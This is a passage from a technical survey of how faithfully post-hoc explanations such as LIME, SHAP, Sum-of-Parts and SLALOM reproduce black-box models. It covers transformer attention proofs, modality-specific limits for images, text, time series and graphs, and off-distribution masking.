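But the number of tests grows even faster. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and the average error per test is 0.18, down from 0.31 for four features. The total error grows even more slowly for the sum of two overlapping products. When there are 18 features and each product uses two thirds of them, scoring every feature 0 gives a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 tests. The totals grow exponentially because they add up errors over an exponential number of tests, so they do not show that a typical prediction gets worse.

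An explanation with one score per feature also does well on insertion for a single product by scoring every feature 0. The output stays at 0 until the last feature is added, so the explanation is wrong only once. R² is a better guide here. If all masks count equally, an additive explanation can capture at most $d/(2^d-1)$ of the variance in a product of $d$ features, which is two thirds for two features, about 1% for ten and 0.002% for twenty.

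You and colleagues conclude that models built from one term per feature are fundamentally unable to handle high-dimensional data. The cause is interaction between features, not correlation as they describe it, because their proofs don't involve any distribution of data. Their conclusion applies to real models only to the extent that those models behave like products of many features. Kang and colleagues found that the large terms usually involve fewer than five features, and additive formulas still had an R² of 0.59 on reviews of more than a thousand words.

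### Scoring groups of features

With groups, a score belongs to a set of features. On insertion, the score counts only when the whole group is present, and on deletion, it is lost as soon as one member is missing. A product of twenty features needs only one group, with a score of 1. "Never fails" needs three groups, which are "never" (−1), "fails" (−1) and the two together (+4). These groups are the same terms as in the exact formula, so the theorem about $m$ groups is encouraging only when $m$ is small, and for an arbitrary function of $d$ features, $m$ can be close to $2^d$.

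The method of You and colleagues, also called Sum-of-Parts, builds a new model around the existing one rather than searching for groups in the existing model's behaviour. A trained attention module selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the features, and the original model, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone. Another trained module assigns the groups weights, many of them zero, and the new model's output is the weighted sum of the predictions. Because the method can wrap any differentiable model, You and colleagues call it model-agnostic, but it uses the wrapped model's hidden states and so needs white-box access.

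The explanation matches the new model perfectly because that model computes its output as the weighted sum. It no longer describes the original model, which is more accurate than the new one.

| Task | Original model | Sum-of-Parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-S, images (error rate) | 0.097 | 0.267 |
| MultiRC, reading questions (error rate) | 0.318 | 0.366 |
| CosmoGrid, maps of matter in the universe (squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 |

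On images, the wrapped model made almost three times as many mistakes, but its error was still the lowest among the 15 self-explaining models compared. A model that saw only the 20% of each image with the highest SHAP scores had an error of 0.306. Performance levelled off at five groups, which is few enough for people to read, and using only two groups raised the error by six percentage points.

A module that chooses the groups might work out the answer itself and encode it in the choice, which would make the weights meaningless. You et al. checked for this by training a separate network to guess an image's class from the outlines of the groups alone. Its accuracy was 0.10% for Sum-of-Parts, no better than chance, but 13.4% for groups taken from one of the other attribution methods. The explanation shows which patches together produced a prediction but not how, because the step from patches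 to prediction is still the original black box.

### Curved and tree-shaped local surrogates

For tabular data, another way to recover more of a black-box model is to keep LIME's procedure but replace its linear model with a nonlinear one. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* lists 15 versions of LIME, including its own, and ten still fit some kind of linear model.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* uses splines, which are sums of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x_j - t)$. This function is flat up to $t$ and then rises in a straight line, so adding several together makes a bent line that can follow a curve. The method can also multiply hinges of different features to represent interactions. Unlike LIME, it draws its samples directly from a ball around the input.

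The tests covered five tabular datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver patients), three types of model and six neighbourhood widths. On average, the splines had a root mean squared error 64.8% lower than LIME's. Most of that improvement came from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, already had an error 47% lower than LIME's, and the splines' error was 32% lower than LEMON's.

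How much the curves add depends on the model and the neighbourhood. These are the errors on the wine data, which has 13 columns:

| Model and neighbourhood width | LIME | LEMON | Splines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Random forest, 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Neural network, 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Neural network, 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |

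Very close to an input, a straight line fits the neural network as well as the splines do, as expected for a smooth function. A forest's output changes in steps, so a straight line can fit it badly even over a short distance.

However, the reader may see a list of feature scores instead of the curves. Each score is the sum of the coefficients of all the hinges that involve that feature. The error in the table is for the full spline formula, and a single number per feature cannot reproduce the bends in its curves.

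*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* fits an ordinary decision tree to the samples around the input, then converts it into a small neural network with one unit for every split and one for every leaf. The network replaces the tree's hard thresholds with gradual ones, so gradient descent can adjust all the splits at once to match the black box. The usual method of growing a tree one split at a time cannot do this. The paper reports consistently higher fidelity than traditional LIME surrogates on several tabular datasets, measured by R² on perturbed copies of the input.

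The paper also argues that the softened tree is still readable, because an input's path from root to leaf can be written as a rule. That path determines the whole prediction in a tree with hard thresholds. With gradual thresholds, an input near a split belongs partly to both sides, so the prediction blends several leaves. The rule then describes only the largest part of the blend and is least accurate near the thresholds, where softening changes the prediction most.

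## Which model architectures resist additive explanations

A model's architecture can also limit how well a sum of separate contributions reproduces its outputs. The architecture is the fixed arrangement of calculations, and training only sets the numbers in it. Most current language models are transformers. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that a simplified transformer cannot compute a sum of one score per word, except in trivial cases. They conclude that LIME, SHAP and other additive explanations cannot describe transformers with high fidelity. The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because two functions can differ on some inputs and still agree closely on most.

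### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. A component called an attention head then mixes these lists. For every token $j$ it computes a value vector $v_j$ and a score $s_j$, and it outputs

$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j , \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ come from the softmax function, so they are positive and sum to one. The output is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors, and if one token's weight goes up, the others must go down. The feed-forward layer, a small neural network, then processes this average together with the vector for the token from which the model computes its answer.

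An additive model of text gives each word a weight $w$ and sums the weights:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i) .$$

For a sentiment classifier, $F$ is usually the log-odds that the text is positive.

Suppose a review consists of the word "perfect" repeated $k$ times. If the transformer has no information about positions, every copy has the same value vector $v$ and the same attention score, so every copy gets an attention weight of $1/k$. The weighted average is $k \cdot \tfrac{1}{k} v = v$ for any $k$. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input for one copy as for fifty and must produce the same output. An additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 adds 1.5 to its output for every extra copy, so no setting of the transformer's parameters can reproduce the additive model.

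The argument still holds if a word's weight depends on its position, because the output would still have to change whenever a copy is placed where its weight isn't zero. It applies to every additive function except constants and functions of the first token alone.

More layers don't help either. After one layer, all the copies of "perfect" again have identical vectors, and these are the same for every $k$, so the same argument applies to each layer up to the last. It also holds in models like GPT-2, where a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The third copy averages three identical vectors and the tenth averages ten, but the result is still $v$.

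Other researchers have used this argument to explain why transformers struggle to count. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) points out that attention without position information or a causal mask preserves only the ratio of the tokens, so "10" and "1100" get the same representation. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard transformer scored 25% to 32% at counting cells of the same colour, while a modified version that could form an unnormalised sum scored 100%.

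### Transformers trained on a linear rule

Leemann and colleagues tested what real transformers learn when the correct rule is a sum. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten words with known weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1 for "bad" and 0 for "movie". They randomly labeled each text positive or negative, with the log-odds of a positive label equal to the sum of the text's word weights. They used these data to train BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every input.

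They then queried the models with "perfect" repeated more and more times. The output of the fully connected networks rose roughly as the rule requires. The transformers gave almost the same output for every length, however many layers they had. These transformers had ordinary position embeddings, which adjust each token's list of numbers by adding values that depend on its place in the text, so the failure isn't confined to the simplified model in the proof.

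The correct SHAP score for each copy of "perfect" is 1.5. SHAP roughly recovered this score from a fully connected network, but for BERT and GPT-2 the scores were too high on short sequences and too low on long ones. A constant output produces this pattern because SHAP divides the same total among more copies as the sequence gets longer. The scores add up to the transformer's actual output, so they differ from 1.5 because of what the transformer learned. The scores would still mislead a reader who used them to predict that deleting half of the copies halves the output.

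Ten copies of "perfect" are also a very unusual input, because their log-odds should be 15, while the log-odds of the training texts have a standard deviation of about 2.4. On ordinary texts from this dataset, averaging is nearly as good as adding, because most texts are close to 15 words long. Multiplying the average weight of the words in a text by 15 reproduces about 96% of the variance of the true sums. A transformer could therefore fit the training data well without learning to add.

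### SLALOM

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that is itself a small attention calculation, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. Every token has a value $v$, which is the output when the token appears alone, and an importance $s$, which determines how much weight it takes from the other tokens:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(t_j)}} .$$

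Adding the same number to every importance changes nothing, so they fix the sum of the importances, for instance at 0.

For example, suppose "great" has a value of +2 and "boring" a value of −1, and the importance of "great" is higher by 1.39. Since $e^{1.39} \approx 4$, "great" gets four times the weight of "boring". The output for "great boring" is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 1.4$. A second "great" raises it to $(8 + 8 - 1)/9 \approx 1.67$, but adding more copies can never raise it above 2.

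If a black-box model really is a SLALOM, we can run this calculation backwards. Querying "great" and "boring" separately gives the two values. Querying them together gives 1.4, so the weight of "great" must be

$$\frac{1.4 - (-1)}{2 - (-1)} = 0.8 ,$$

and the difference in importance is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. In general, one query per token finds all the values. One more query for each token except a reference token, pairing it with a token of a different value, finds all the importances. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens that makes $2|V|-1$ queries, provided the model isn't constant.

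This minimal procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues use two others in practice. SLALOM-eff fits the values and importances to the model's outputs on random pairs of tokens from the text. Pairs are quick to process, and explaining one prediction from 5,000 samples took 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP. SLALOM-fidel fits them to the model's outputs on copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

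A four-layer BERT gives a small real case where SLALOM fits and an additive formula does not:

| Input | BERT's log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| "perfect" | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 2.5 |
| "worst" | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −2.5 |
| "worst perfect" | 0.0 |

Since "perfect perfect" has the same output as "perfect", an additive formula has to give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second place. It must then predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", the same as for "worst" alone. A SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05, the average of the two words' scores, 2.5 and −2.6.

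But SLALOM cannot reproduce the sentiment model's output for "never fails". SLALOM outputs a weighted average of the words' values. "Never" and "fails" each have a value of −1, so the average is −1 whatever the weights, while the sentiment model outputs +2. In SLALOM, one word can change another's weight but not its value, so it cannot represent two words that mean something different together. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

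### How much better SLALOM predicts

Leemann and colleagues also fitted surrogates to the transformers they had trained on the linear rule. These are the mean squared errors in log-odds:

| Transformer | Linear | Linear, with a weight per word and position | SLALOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT, 1 layer | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
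| DistilBERT, 12 layers | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

SLALOM has the lowest error for all six, by a small margin for GPT-2 and a large one for BERT. The position-specific formula can express everything the plain linear one can, so its higher error must come from the fitting method, which penalizes large weights.

The linear errors are also small in absolute terms. The true log-odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear surrogate has an R² between 0.91 and 0.96, even though, by the theorem, no linear formula can match such a model exactly.

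Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs white-box access because it traces a prediction back through the network. LIME and SHAP did about as well as layer-wise relevance propagation.

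Some of this advantage may come from the samples, because SLALOM-fidel learns from texts with a few deleted tokens and is tested on the same kind of text, while LIME and Kernel SHAP also have to fit texts with most of the words missing. Fitting an additive formula to the same light deletions would separate the effect of the samples from the effect of the formula. The gain in R² from a 70% reduction also depends on the starting point, since it would raise an R² of 0.90 to 0.97 but an R² of 0.20 to 0.76.

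SLALOM has no such lead when the test only uses the ranking of the words. For these tests, Leemann and colleagues combine the two scores into one number per token, $v\,e^{s}$. On film reviews, linearised SLALOM and SHAP tie at 0.032 in the paper's version of the insertion test, where lower is better. (The caption labels it a deletion test, but the text and the direction of the scores fit insertion.) On the deletion test, where higher is better, SHAP scores 0.868 and linearised SLALOM 0.866. On restaurant reviews, SHAP is clearly ahead in deletion, with 0.854 against 0.801 for SLALOM-eff and 0.687 for SLALOM-fidel.

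Combining $v_i$ and $s_i$ into the single linearised score $v_i e^{s_i}$ also loses information. The slope of SLALOM's output $F$ as a token fades out is $\alpha_i\,(v_i - F)$, which is proportional to the linearised score only if $F$ is 0. In a very positive review, a mildly positive word lowers the average, so its slope is negative while its linearised score is positive.

### Start tokens and positions

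The proof depends on a text in which every token is identical. BERT never receives such a text, because its inputs always begin with a special classification token. Many other language models also add a start token. Leemann and colleagues treat the classification token as an ordinary word in their analysis.

Adding one fixed token to the input is enough to invalidate the argument. If a start token has a value of zero and the same score as "perfect", then the average with $k$ copies of "perfect" is $\tfrac{k}{k+1}v$, which is $\tfrac12 v$ for one copy, $\tfrac23 v$ for two and $\tfrac34 v$ for three. The attention output therefore depends on $k$, and the feed-forward layer could in principle convert it into a count.

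Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found that small models do use a start token this way. They trained one-layer models to report how often each token occurs in a sequence of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. Without a start token, models with softmax came close to 100% accuracy only when the feed-forward layer had at least about one unit per token in the alphabet. With a start token, they needed far fewer units, and the weight on that token served as a proxy for the count.

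Other papers describe the start token's role in similar terms. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) constructs a layer that outputs both $C/(i+1)$ and $1/(i+1)$, where $C$ is a count over the first $i$ tokens, so their ratio is the count. The start token is a bias term in the trained circuit that *Contextual Counting* (2024) examines, and it adds pseudo-counts (imaginary extra observations) in a construction from *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026). But a model that can represent a count may not learn to count in a way that generalises. According to *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), a start token fixes severe counting failures on inputs like the training data and helps less on other inputs.

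The proof also omits position embeddings. Leemann and colleagues argue that including them would make no practical difference. To produce a sum, the feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and there are far more sequences than a layer of realistic size can handle.

This argument is weak because it only limits how many unrelated input-output pairs a network can memorise. A linear regression with 30,000 word weights can't memorise more than about 30,000 unrelated pairs either, yet it adds up the weights of any text correctly. A network only has to multiply an average by the number of words to turn it into a sum. The experiments are better evidence that trained transformers don't do this.

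A weaker version of the theorem holds for modern position encodings. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that if a token is repeated after a fixed opening, the representation of the last copy approaches that of the token alone as the number of copies grows. In the example with a start token, $\tfrac{k}{k+1}v$ likewise approaches $v$. An additive function would have to keep growing, so the mismatch returns for long repetitions.

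### Additive fits around a single input

The theorem also concerns a single formula for texts of every length, whereas LIME and SHAP fit a new formula to each input. Whether masking deletes words or replaces them affects how close to additive the attention model appears around a given text.

Replacing a word with a placeholder that has the same attention score leaves the softmax denominator unchanged. Each word then contributes $\alpha_i v_i$ if it is present and $\alpha_i v_h$ if it is replaced, where $v_h$ is the placeholder's value, so the total is exactly additive. Behrens and colleagues use the same fact for counting, since at a fixed length an average is a sum divided by a constant.

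Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the weights LIME returns for a one-layer attention model with position embeddings when it replaces words with a placeholder. For long texts, a word's weight is roughly proportional to its attention times its value, minus the same product for the placeholder in that position. The formula closely matched the weights from the LIME software, even on reviews with repeated words, a case the proof excludes. The formula describes what the additive fit measures, but not how much of the model's output the fit reproduces.

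Deleting words does change the denominator. If the deleted words held a share $A$ of the total attention, the output of a SLALOM changes by

$$-\frac{1}{1-A} \sum_{i \text{ deleted}} \alpha_i\,(v_i - F) .$$

The sum is additive, so the interaction comes only from the factor in front of it. In a 100-word text with equal attention weights, deleting one to ten words gives a factor between 1.01 and 1.11, so a constant factor of 1.06 is always within 5% of the true one. In "great boring", "great" receives 80% of the attention, so deleting it gives a factor of 5. The sum alone predicts a drop of 0.48, but the real drop is 2.4.

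Softmax alone should therefore make additive explanations worst on short texts and on texts where a few words receive most of the attention. Kang and colleagues, however, found that additive formulas fitted DistilBERT better on short film reviews than on long ones. DistilBERT's stacked attention and feed-forward layers can create other interactions, so the fixed sum of the attention weights is probably not the main reason additive explanations fit less well on long reviews.

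### Matching the surrogate to the model

Leemann and colleagues recommend choosing a surrogate that the model's architecture can easily represent:

| Model | Suggested surrogate |
| --- | --- |
| Linear and logistic regression, ReLU networks | Linear formula |
| Generalized additive models, tree ensembles | One curve per feature |
| Transformers | SLALOM |

A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A linear formula can therefore match its output exactly in a small enough region around almost any input. Deleting a word usually moves the input far outside that region, so the match is little evidence that explanations based on masks are faithful.

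A surrogate that fits a curve to each feature can follow the steps in a tree ensemble's output, which straight lines can't. But an ensemble is exactly additive only if no tree combines features. How well the surrogate fits therefore depends on what the trees learned, and also on correlations in the data, which affect trees and smooth models differently.

State-space models such as Mamba process a text one token at a time and update a summary of fixed size. They have no softmax over the whole text, so the proof doesn't apply to them. They aren't additive either, because the current token affects how much of the old summary remains. Leemann and colleagues fitted SLALOM to Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, and to BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion, and compared the scores with the words that people had marked as important in restaurant reviews. The importance scores had an AUC of 0.712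 for BLOOM and 0.437, worse than guessing, for Mamba. The value scores had an AUC of 0.739 for BLOOM and 0.615 for Mamba. This fits the idea that importance scores are meaningful only in models where a softmax weights tokens relative to one another, but agreement with people's annotations measures plausibility, not fidelity to the model.

Another of their tests fits the idea less well. On a fully connected network without attention that classifies film reviews from word frequencies, linearised SLALOM had a deletion score of 0.960, compared with 0.948 for LIME and 0.802 for SHAP. Either SLALOM is flexible enough to suit other models, or a test of rankings cannot detect whether a surrogate has the right form.

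Evidence from larger language models has the same limitation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares scores built from a graph of attributions with a simpler method, row attribution, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The graph method did better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. This suggests that row attribution misses part of how these models use their context, but the tests perturb inputs in order of importance and don't measure how well a sum of scores predicts the output.

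Leemann and colleagues advise against using SLALOM when the type of language model is unknown, as it often is with black-box access. A user who doesn't know the type can fit SLALOM and an additive formula to the same masked texts and keep whichever better predicts the model's outputs on masks not used for fitting.

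## How images, text, time series and graphs limit fidelity

An explanation can reproduce only the model behavior that its features can express. For example, the reviews "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words. Suppose a model scores the first +2 and the second −2. If an explanation's features record only which words are present, it must predict the same score for both reviews. Its best prediction is 0, which gives an R² of 0 on this pair. Adding interaction terms doesn't help, because the features contain no information about word order.

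More generally, let $X$ be the full input and $Z$ the values of its interpretable features. On any set of inputs, the highest R² that a formula based on $Z$ can reach is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Z]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\bigr)},$$

which is the share of the output variance that remains after replacing every output with the average over inputs that have the same feature values. For an additive formula, the limit is this ratio times the additive share of those averages.

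Masked copies of a single input don't show everything that an explanation's features miss. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) points out that if missing parts always get the same replacement, each mask of a text or image corresponds to exactly one altered input. The ratio of masks to altered inputs is then 1, which suggests that the features miss nothing. But deleting words never reorders them, so the explanation's failure to capture word order appears only when it is tested on other inputs.

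### Image regions

The score of an image patch shows where the evidence is in the picture, but not whether the network used the patch's colour, outline or texture. Patch scores can also miss fine patterns that fill the picture. If a network recognises a fabric by its weave, repainting one patch leaves the weave visible everywhere else, so every patch may get a low score even though the weave determines the output.

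Neighbouring patches often carry the same evidence, so adding their scores can overstate their joint effect. In the LIMEtree paper, Sokol and Flach applied LIME to a photograph of an Eskimo dog, filling each removed patch with its average colour. The two most important patches were adjacent and had scores of 0.41 and 0.33. With only the first intact, the network gave the correct class a probability of 77%. According to the explanation, restoring the second should have added 33 percentage points, for a total of 110%, but it added 4. This is a harsh test of a local fit, because LIME gives little weight to copies with so few patches intact. Still, a reader who sees two large scores can't tell that either patch is nearly sufficient alone.

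Kang and colleagues found the same redundancy when they used SPEX on an image-and-text model that captioned a picture "A dog playing with a basketball". Different parts of the dog interacted negatively, meaning that together they contributed less than the sum of their separate effects. The dog and the ball interacted positively.

The size of the patches and the replacement colour also affect the result. Sokol and Flach repainted more and more patches and measured how far the probability of the original class moved. Average colours hid less from the network than any single colour did, and the difference grew with the number of patches, because a small patch is often nearly uniform already. With the same random masks, switching from average colours to black changed the top two scores on the dog photograph from 0.41 and 0.33 to 0.30 and 0.33, which reversed their order. The background of that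 photograph is snow, which still looks like snow when painted in its average colour, so an explanation that uses average colours can't measure how much the snow matters.

### Word order and negation

*ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which word features fail to explain a sentiment model's predictions. The model classified "He never fails in any exam" as positive, and a sentence about someone who never attends lectures and so fails his exams as negative. Anchors, a method that looks for a rule sufficient to determine the model's output, returned the same rule for both, that the sentence contains "never" and "fails".

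LIME gave high positive scores to both "not" and "bad" in "Bob is not a bad boy", and to both words in "never fails".

ReX adds features for position, such as "*fails* comes directly after *never*". These features have to vary in the sample, so ReX also deletes words and swaps neighbouring ones when it generates copies of the sentence. With these features, "not" and "bad" each got a negative score, and "not" coming before "bad" got the highest positive score.

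Liu and Zhang tested LIME with and without position features on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using 2,210 sentences and 10,000 variants of each. They counted LIME's formula as making a prediction if its value was more than 0.1 from zero, and as correct if its sign matched the classifier's output. Ordinary LIME made a prediction for 10.0% of the variants and was right on 80.1% of those. With position features, it made a prediction for 51.1% of the variants and was right on 95.6% of those.

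As with SLALOM, part of the gain may come from the sample, because ordinary LIME learned from copies in the original word order, while the test included reordered sentences. The program only swapped neighbouring words, so the test barely covers larger changes in order, such as moving a whole clause.

Sokol and Flach suggest treating a group of words such as "never fails" as a single feature. This keeps the phrase's meaning, but someone has to choose the groups before knowing which phrases the model treats as units.

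### Timing and frequency

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart's electrical signal. Changing one point among thousands rarely affects a model's output, so programs usually group neighbouring points into segments. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) does this in two ways, by cutting the series into equal windows and by placing the boundaries so that the points in each segment stay as close as possible to the segment's average. *TS-MULE* (2021) notes that image patches mostly correspond to something a person recognises, whereas a series is hard to divide meaningfully without expert knowledge.

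A list of important points also leaves out their relative timing. Liu and Zhang tested ReX on a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings. In one example, Anchors attributed the anomaly to several separate points. With timing features, it attributed the anomaly to the presence of points 413 and 425 with at least three points between them, a rule that also applies when the gap has a different length. Across the test recordings, timing features raised LIME's precision (the share of its predictions that were correct) from 75.3% to 88.1% and its coverage (the share of variants with a prediction) from 8.2% to 30.7%. For Anchors, coverage rose from 4.6% to 8.7%, but precision fell from 99.3% to 93.5%. These figures are weak evidence because the test set contained only nine anomalous recordings.

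Frequency is harder to express than timing because a steady vibration is present in every segment. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) ran LIME on an artificial signal whose distinguishing feature was a dominant frequency. LIME listed only a few moments, which wrongly suggests that something happened at those times. Combining 100 runs with different random seeds highlighted the entire sine wave. This is more accurate, but it loses the short list that made the explanation readable, and the reader still has to recognise that the highlighted wave means a frequency.

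Features that represent frequencies are a better option. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) divides the signal into short windows, splits each window into frequencies, and removes pieces of the resulting grid. This gave higher average faithfulness than time segments for every method tested except Kernel SHAP, even though, according to the paper, removing a stretch of time has an inherent advantage in changing the output.

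### Edges in a graph

A graph neural network takes a network of nodes and edges as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. In each layer, every node combines messages from its neighbours. The edges are the natural features, but removing one can mean either deleting it or keeping it and blocking its message. Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 3 and 3 from three neighbours and gets 4. Deleting the first edge leaves two messages with an average of 3, so the edge's effect is a drop of 1. Blocking its message instead gives $(0+3+3)/3 = 2$, a drop of 2.

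Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, used nine datasets to test how much this choice matters. They built one ranking of the edges for each meaning of "remove", then evaluated both rankings under both meanings. In each evaluation, they removed up to half of the edges, most important first, and scored the ranking by the area under the curve of the drop in output. For networks that simply add up messages, the two meanings are equivalent, and the measured outputs agreed to within 0.00001. In the other 11 usable combinations of dataset and network, the network divides by the number of neighbours or uses attention. In nine of these, each ranking scored higher under the meaning used to build it.

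In one of those 11 combinations, the network had to judge how far apart two identical shapes were in a graph. The ranking built by blocking messages led the other by 1.24 when the test also blocked messages, but by 0.11 when the test deleted edges. The model and the two rankings were the same in both tests.

These rankings came from gradients, which require white-box access, and the areas are not R² values. But the ambiguity affects black-box explanations too. With only black-box access, a program can edit the graph but can't block a message inside the network, so it always measures the effect of deleting the edge, which includes the extra weight that the remaining edges receive.

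### Inputs the model never meets

Deleting edges can make a molecule chemically implausible, and painting patches of a picture black or deleting half the words of a review also produces unrealistic inputs. The model still returns an output for each of these off-distribution inputs, and a surrogate fits those outputs like any others, so the explanation may describe behaviour that the model never shows in use.

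The same applies to fidelity scores. The R² values for SPEX are measured on texts with random masks that keep about half of the features. They therefore show how well the formula reproduces the model on half-erased texts, and the match on whole texts could be better or worse.

Sokol and Flach point out that deleting a word from text doesn't require replacing it. But a model that accepts broken sentences may never have trained on them, so its output can still reflect the broken grammar as well as the missing word.

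Several papers have measured how fragments of graphs differ from whole graphs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compared whole graphs with the part that an ideal explanation would select and with the part left over, and found that both differed clearly from the originals. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes this difference as a confounder, because a change in output may come from the lost information or from how unusual the fragment is.

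Removing edges that contain no information about the answer can separate the two causes, because it should leave accuracy unchanged. When *GInX-Eval* (2023) removed such edges from molecules, the network's accuracy fell, but it no longer fell once the network had trained on graphs with missing edges.

A model can also be built to behave differently on off-distribution inputs than on real ones, so that its explanations mislead.

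### What the remedies measure

One remedy is to make smaller changes. *s-LIME* (2022) fades a segment part of the way towards black in an image, or towards zero in a time series, instead of removing it. If the maximum fade is 10%, every altered input looks much like the original. The resulting scores measure the model's response to slight fading, which can be very different from its response to a missing segment. The method can't handle text, because a word can't be partly faded. For graphs, *Towards Robust Fidelity* removes a random share of the selected edges, which keeps the graph closer to a normal one.

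The other remedies either fill in the missing part with realistic data or change the model. To see how they differ, suppose two microphones always record the same sound and a model uses only the first.

| How to remove microphone 1 | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace it with silence | The output changes, so microphone 1 gets all the credit | What does the model do if this channel goes silent? |
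| Fill it in realistically from microphone 2 | The output stays the same | Does the channel contain anything that the rest of the input doesn't reveal? |
| Conditional Shapley values | Each microphone gets half the credit | How much does each channel reveal about the output? |
| Retrain the model without it | The new model uses microphone 2 and is equally accurate | Does the channel add anything that a model could learn from? |

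Either recording is enough to determine the model's output, so under conditional Shapley values, whichever microphone comes first in the order gets all the credit. Each comes first half the time, so microphone 2 gets half the total even though the model doesn't use it. This score is wrong for finding out which channels the model uses but right for predicting the output from one channel.

Realistic infilling gives one plausible completion, while conditional sampling averages over many. Both need a second model to produce the completions, so the explanation also depends on what that model tends to generate. If an image generator replaces a child with an empty lawn, the score measures how the black box's output differs between the child and the lawn. Sokol and Flach considered context-aware retouching one of the most appealing ways to remove a patch, but thought it hard to automate unless each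 patch is a self-contained object.

Generative models have made it easier to remove chosen items from a sentence or image. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Attribution*, used a large language model to rewrite sentences and an image generator to repaint objects. For text, they took 250 sentences from each of four datasets and requested ten edits per sentence, each specifying which items to keep and which to remove. Across the text and image tests, 96.8% of the edits met the request. With a smaller language model, the rate was 91% to 92%. These checks covered only the listed items, so they would miss anything else the generator changed.

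Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar to the model, but it also changes the model being explained. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, *GInX-Eval* removed 90% of the edges, starting with those known to be informative. Performance fell by 0.25 in the original network and by 0.18 in a network fine-tuned on such graphs. Roughly 0.07 of the original drop may therefore have come from unfamiliar inputs. This is only an estimate, because fine-tuning can also teach the network to use clues it previously ignored. Retraining also requires far more than black-box access.

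The best remedy depends on the purpose. Realistic replacements make sense for predicting what a deployed model will do on ordinary inputs, if it's acceptable for correlated features to share credit. A blunt replacement is a more direct way to find out which parts of the input the model uses, though it's safer to try several and see whether the explanation changes. Retraining shows what information the data contain, so it reveals little about any one model.

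### Turning generated text into a number

A surrogate needs one number for each masked input, but a language model that answers questions returns text. Someone first has to reduce the answer to a number, and the explanation then applies only to that number.

Kang and colleagues use the log-probability of the original answer. They first generate an answer $y$ from the full prompt. For each mask $z$ they then calculate how likely the model is to produce the same $T$ tokens from the masked prompt $h(z)$:

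$$s(z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\bigl(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,h(z)\bigr).$$

This score doesn't show what the model would write instead, and it may fall even when the model gives the same answer in different words. For example, if masking the prompt changes the model's answer from "The usual dose is 50 mg" to "Take fifty milligrams", the score falls even though both answers give the patient the same dose.

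The average also dilutes the effect of the words that matter. If the probability of the one decisive token in a 20-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.01 while the others stay the same, the score drops by $4.5/20 = 0.225$. It would drop by about the same amount if every token went from 0.9 to 0.72, which might not change the answer.

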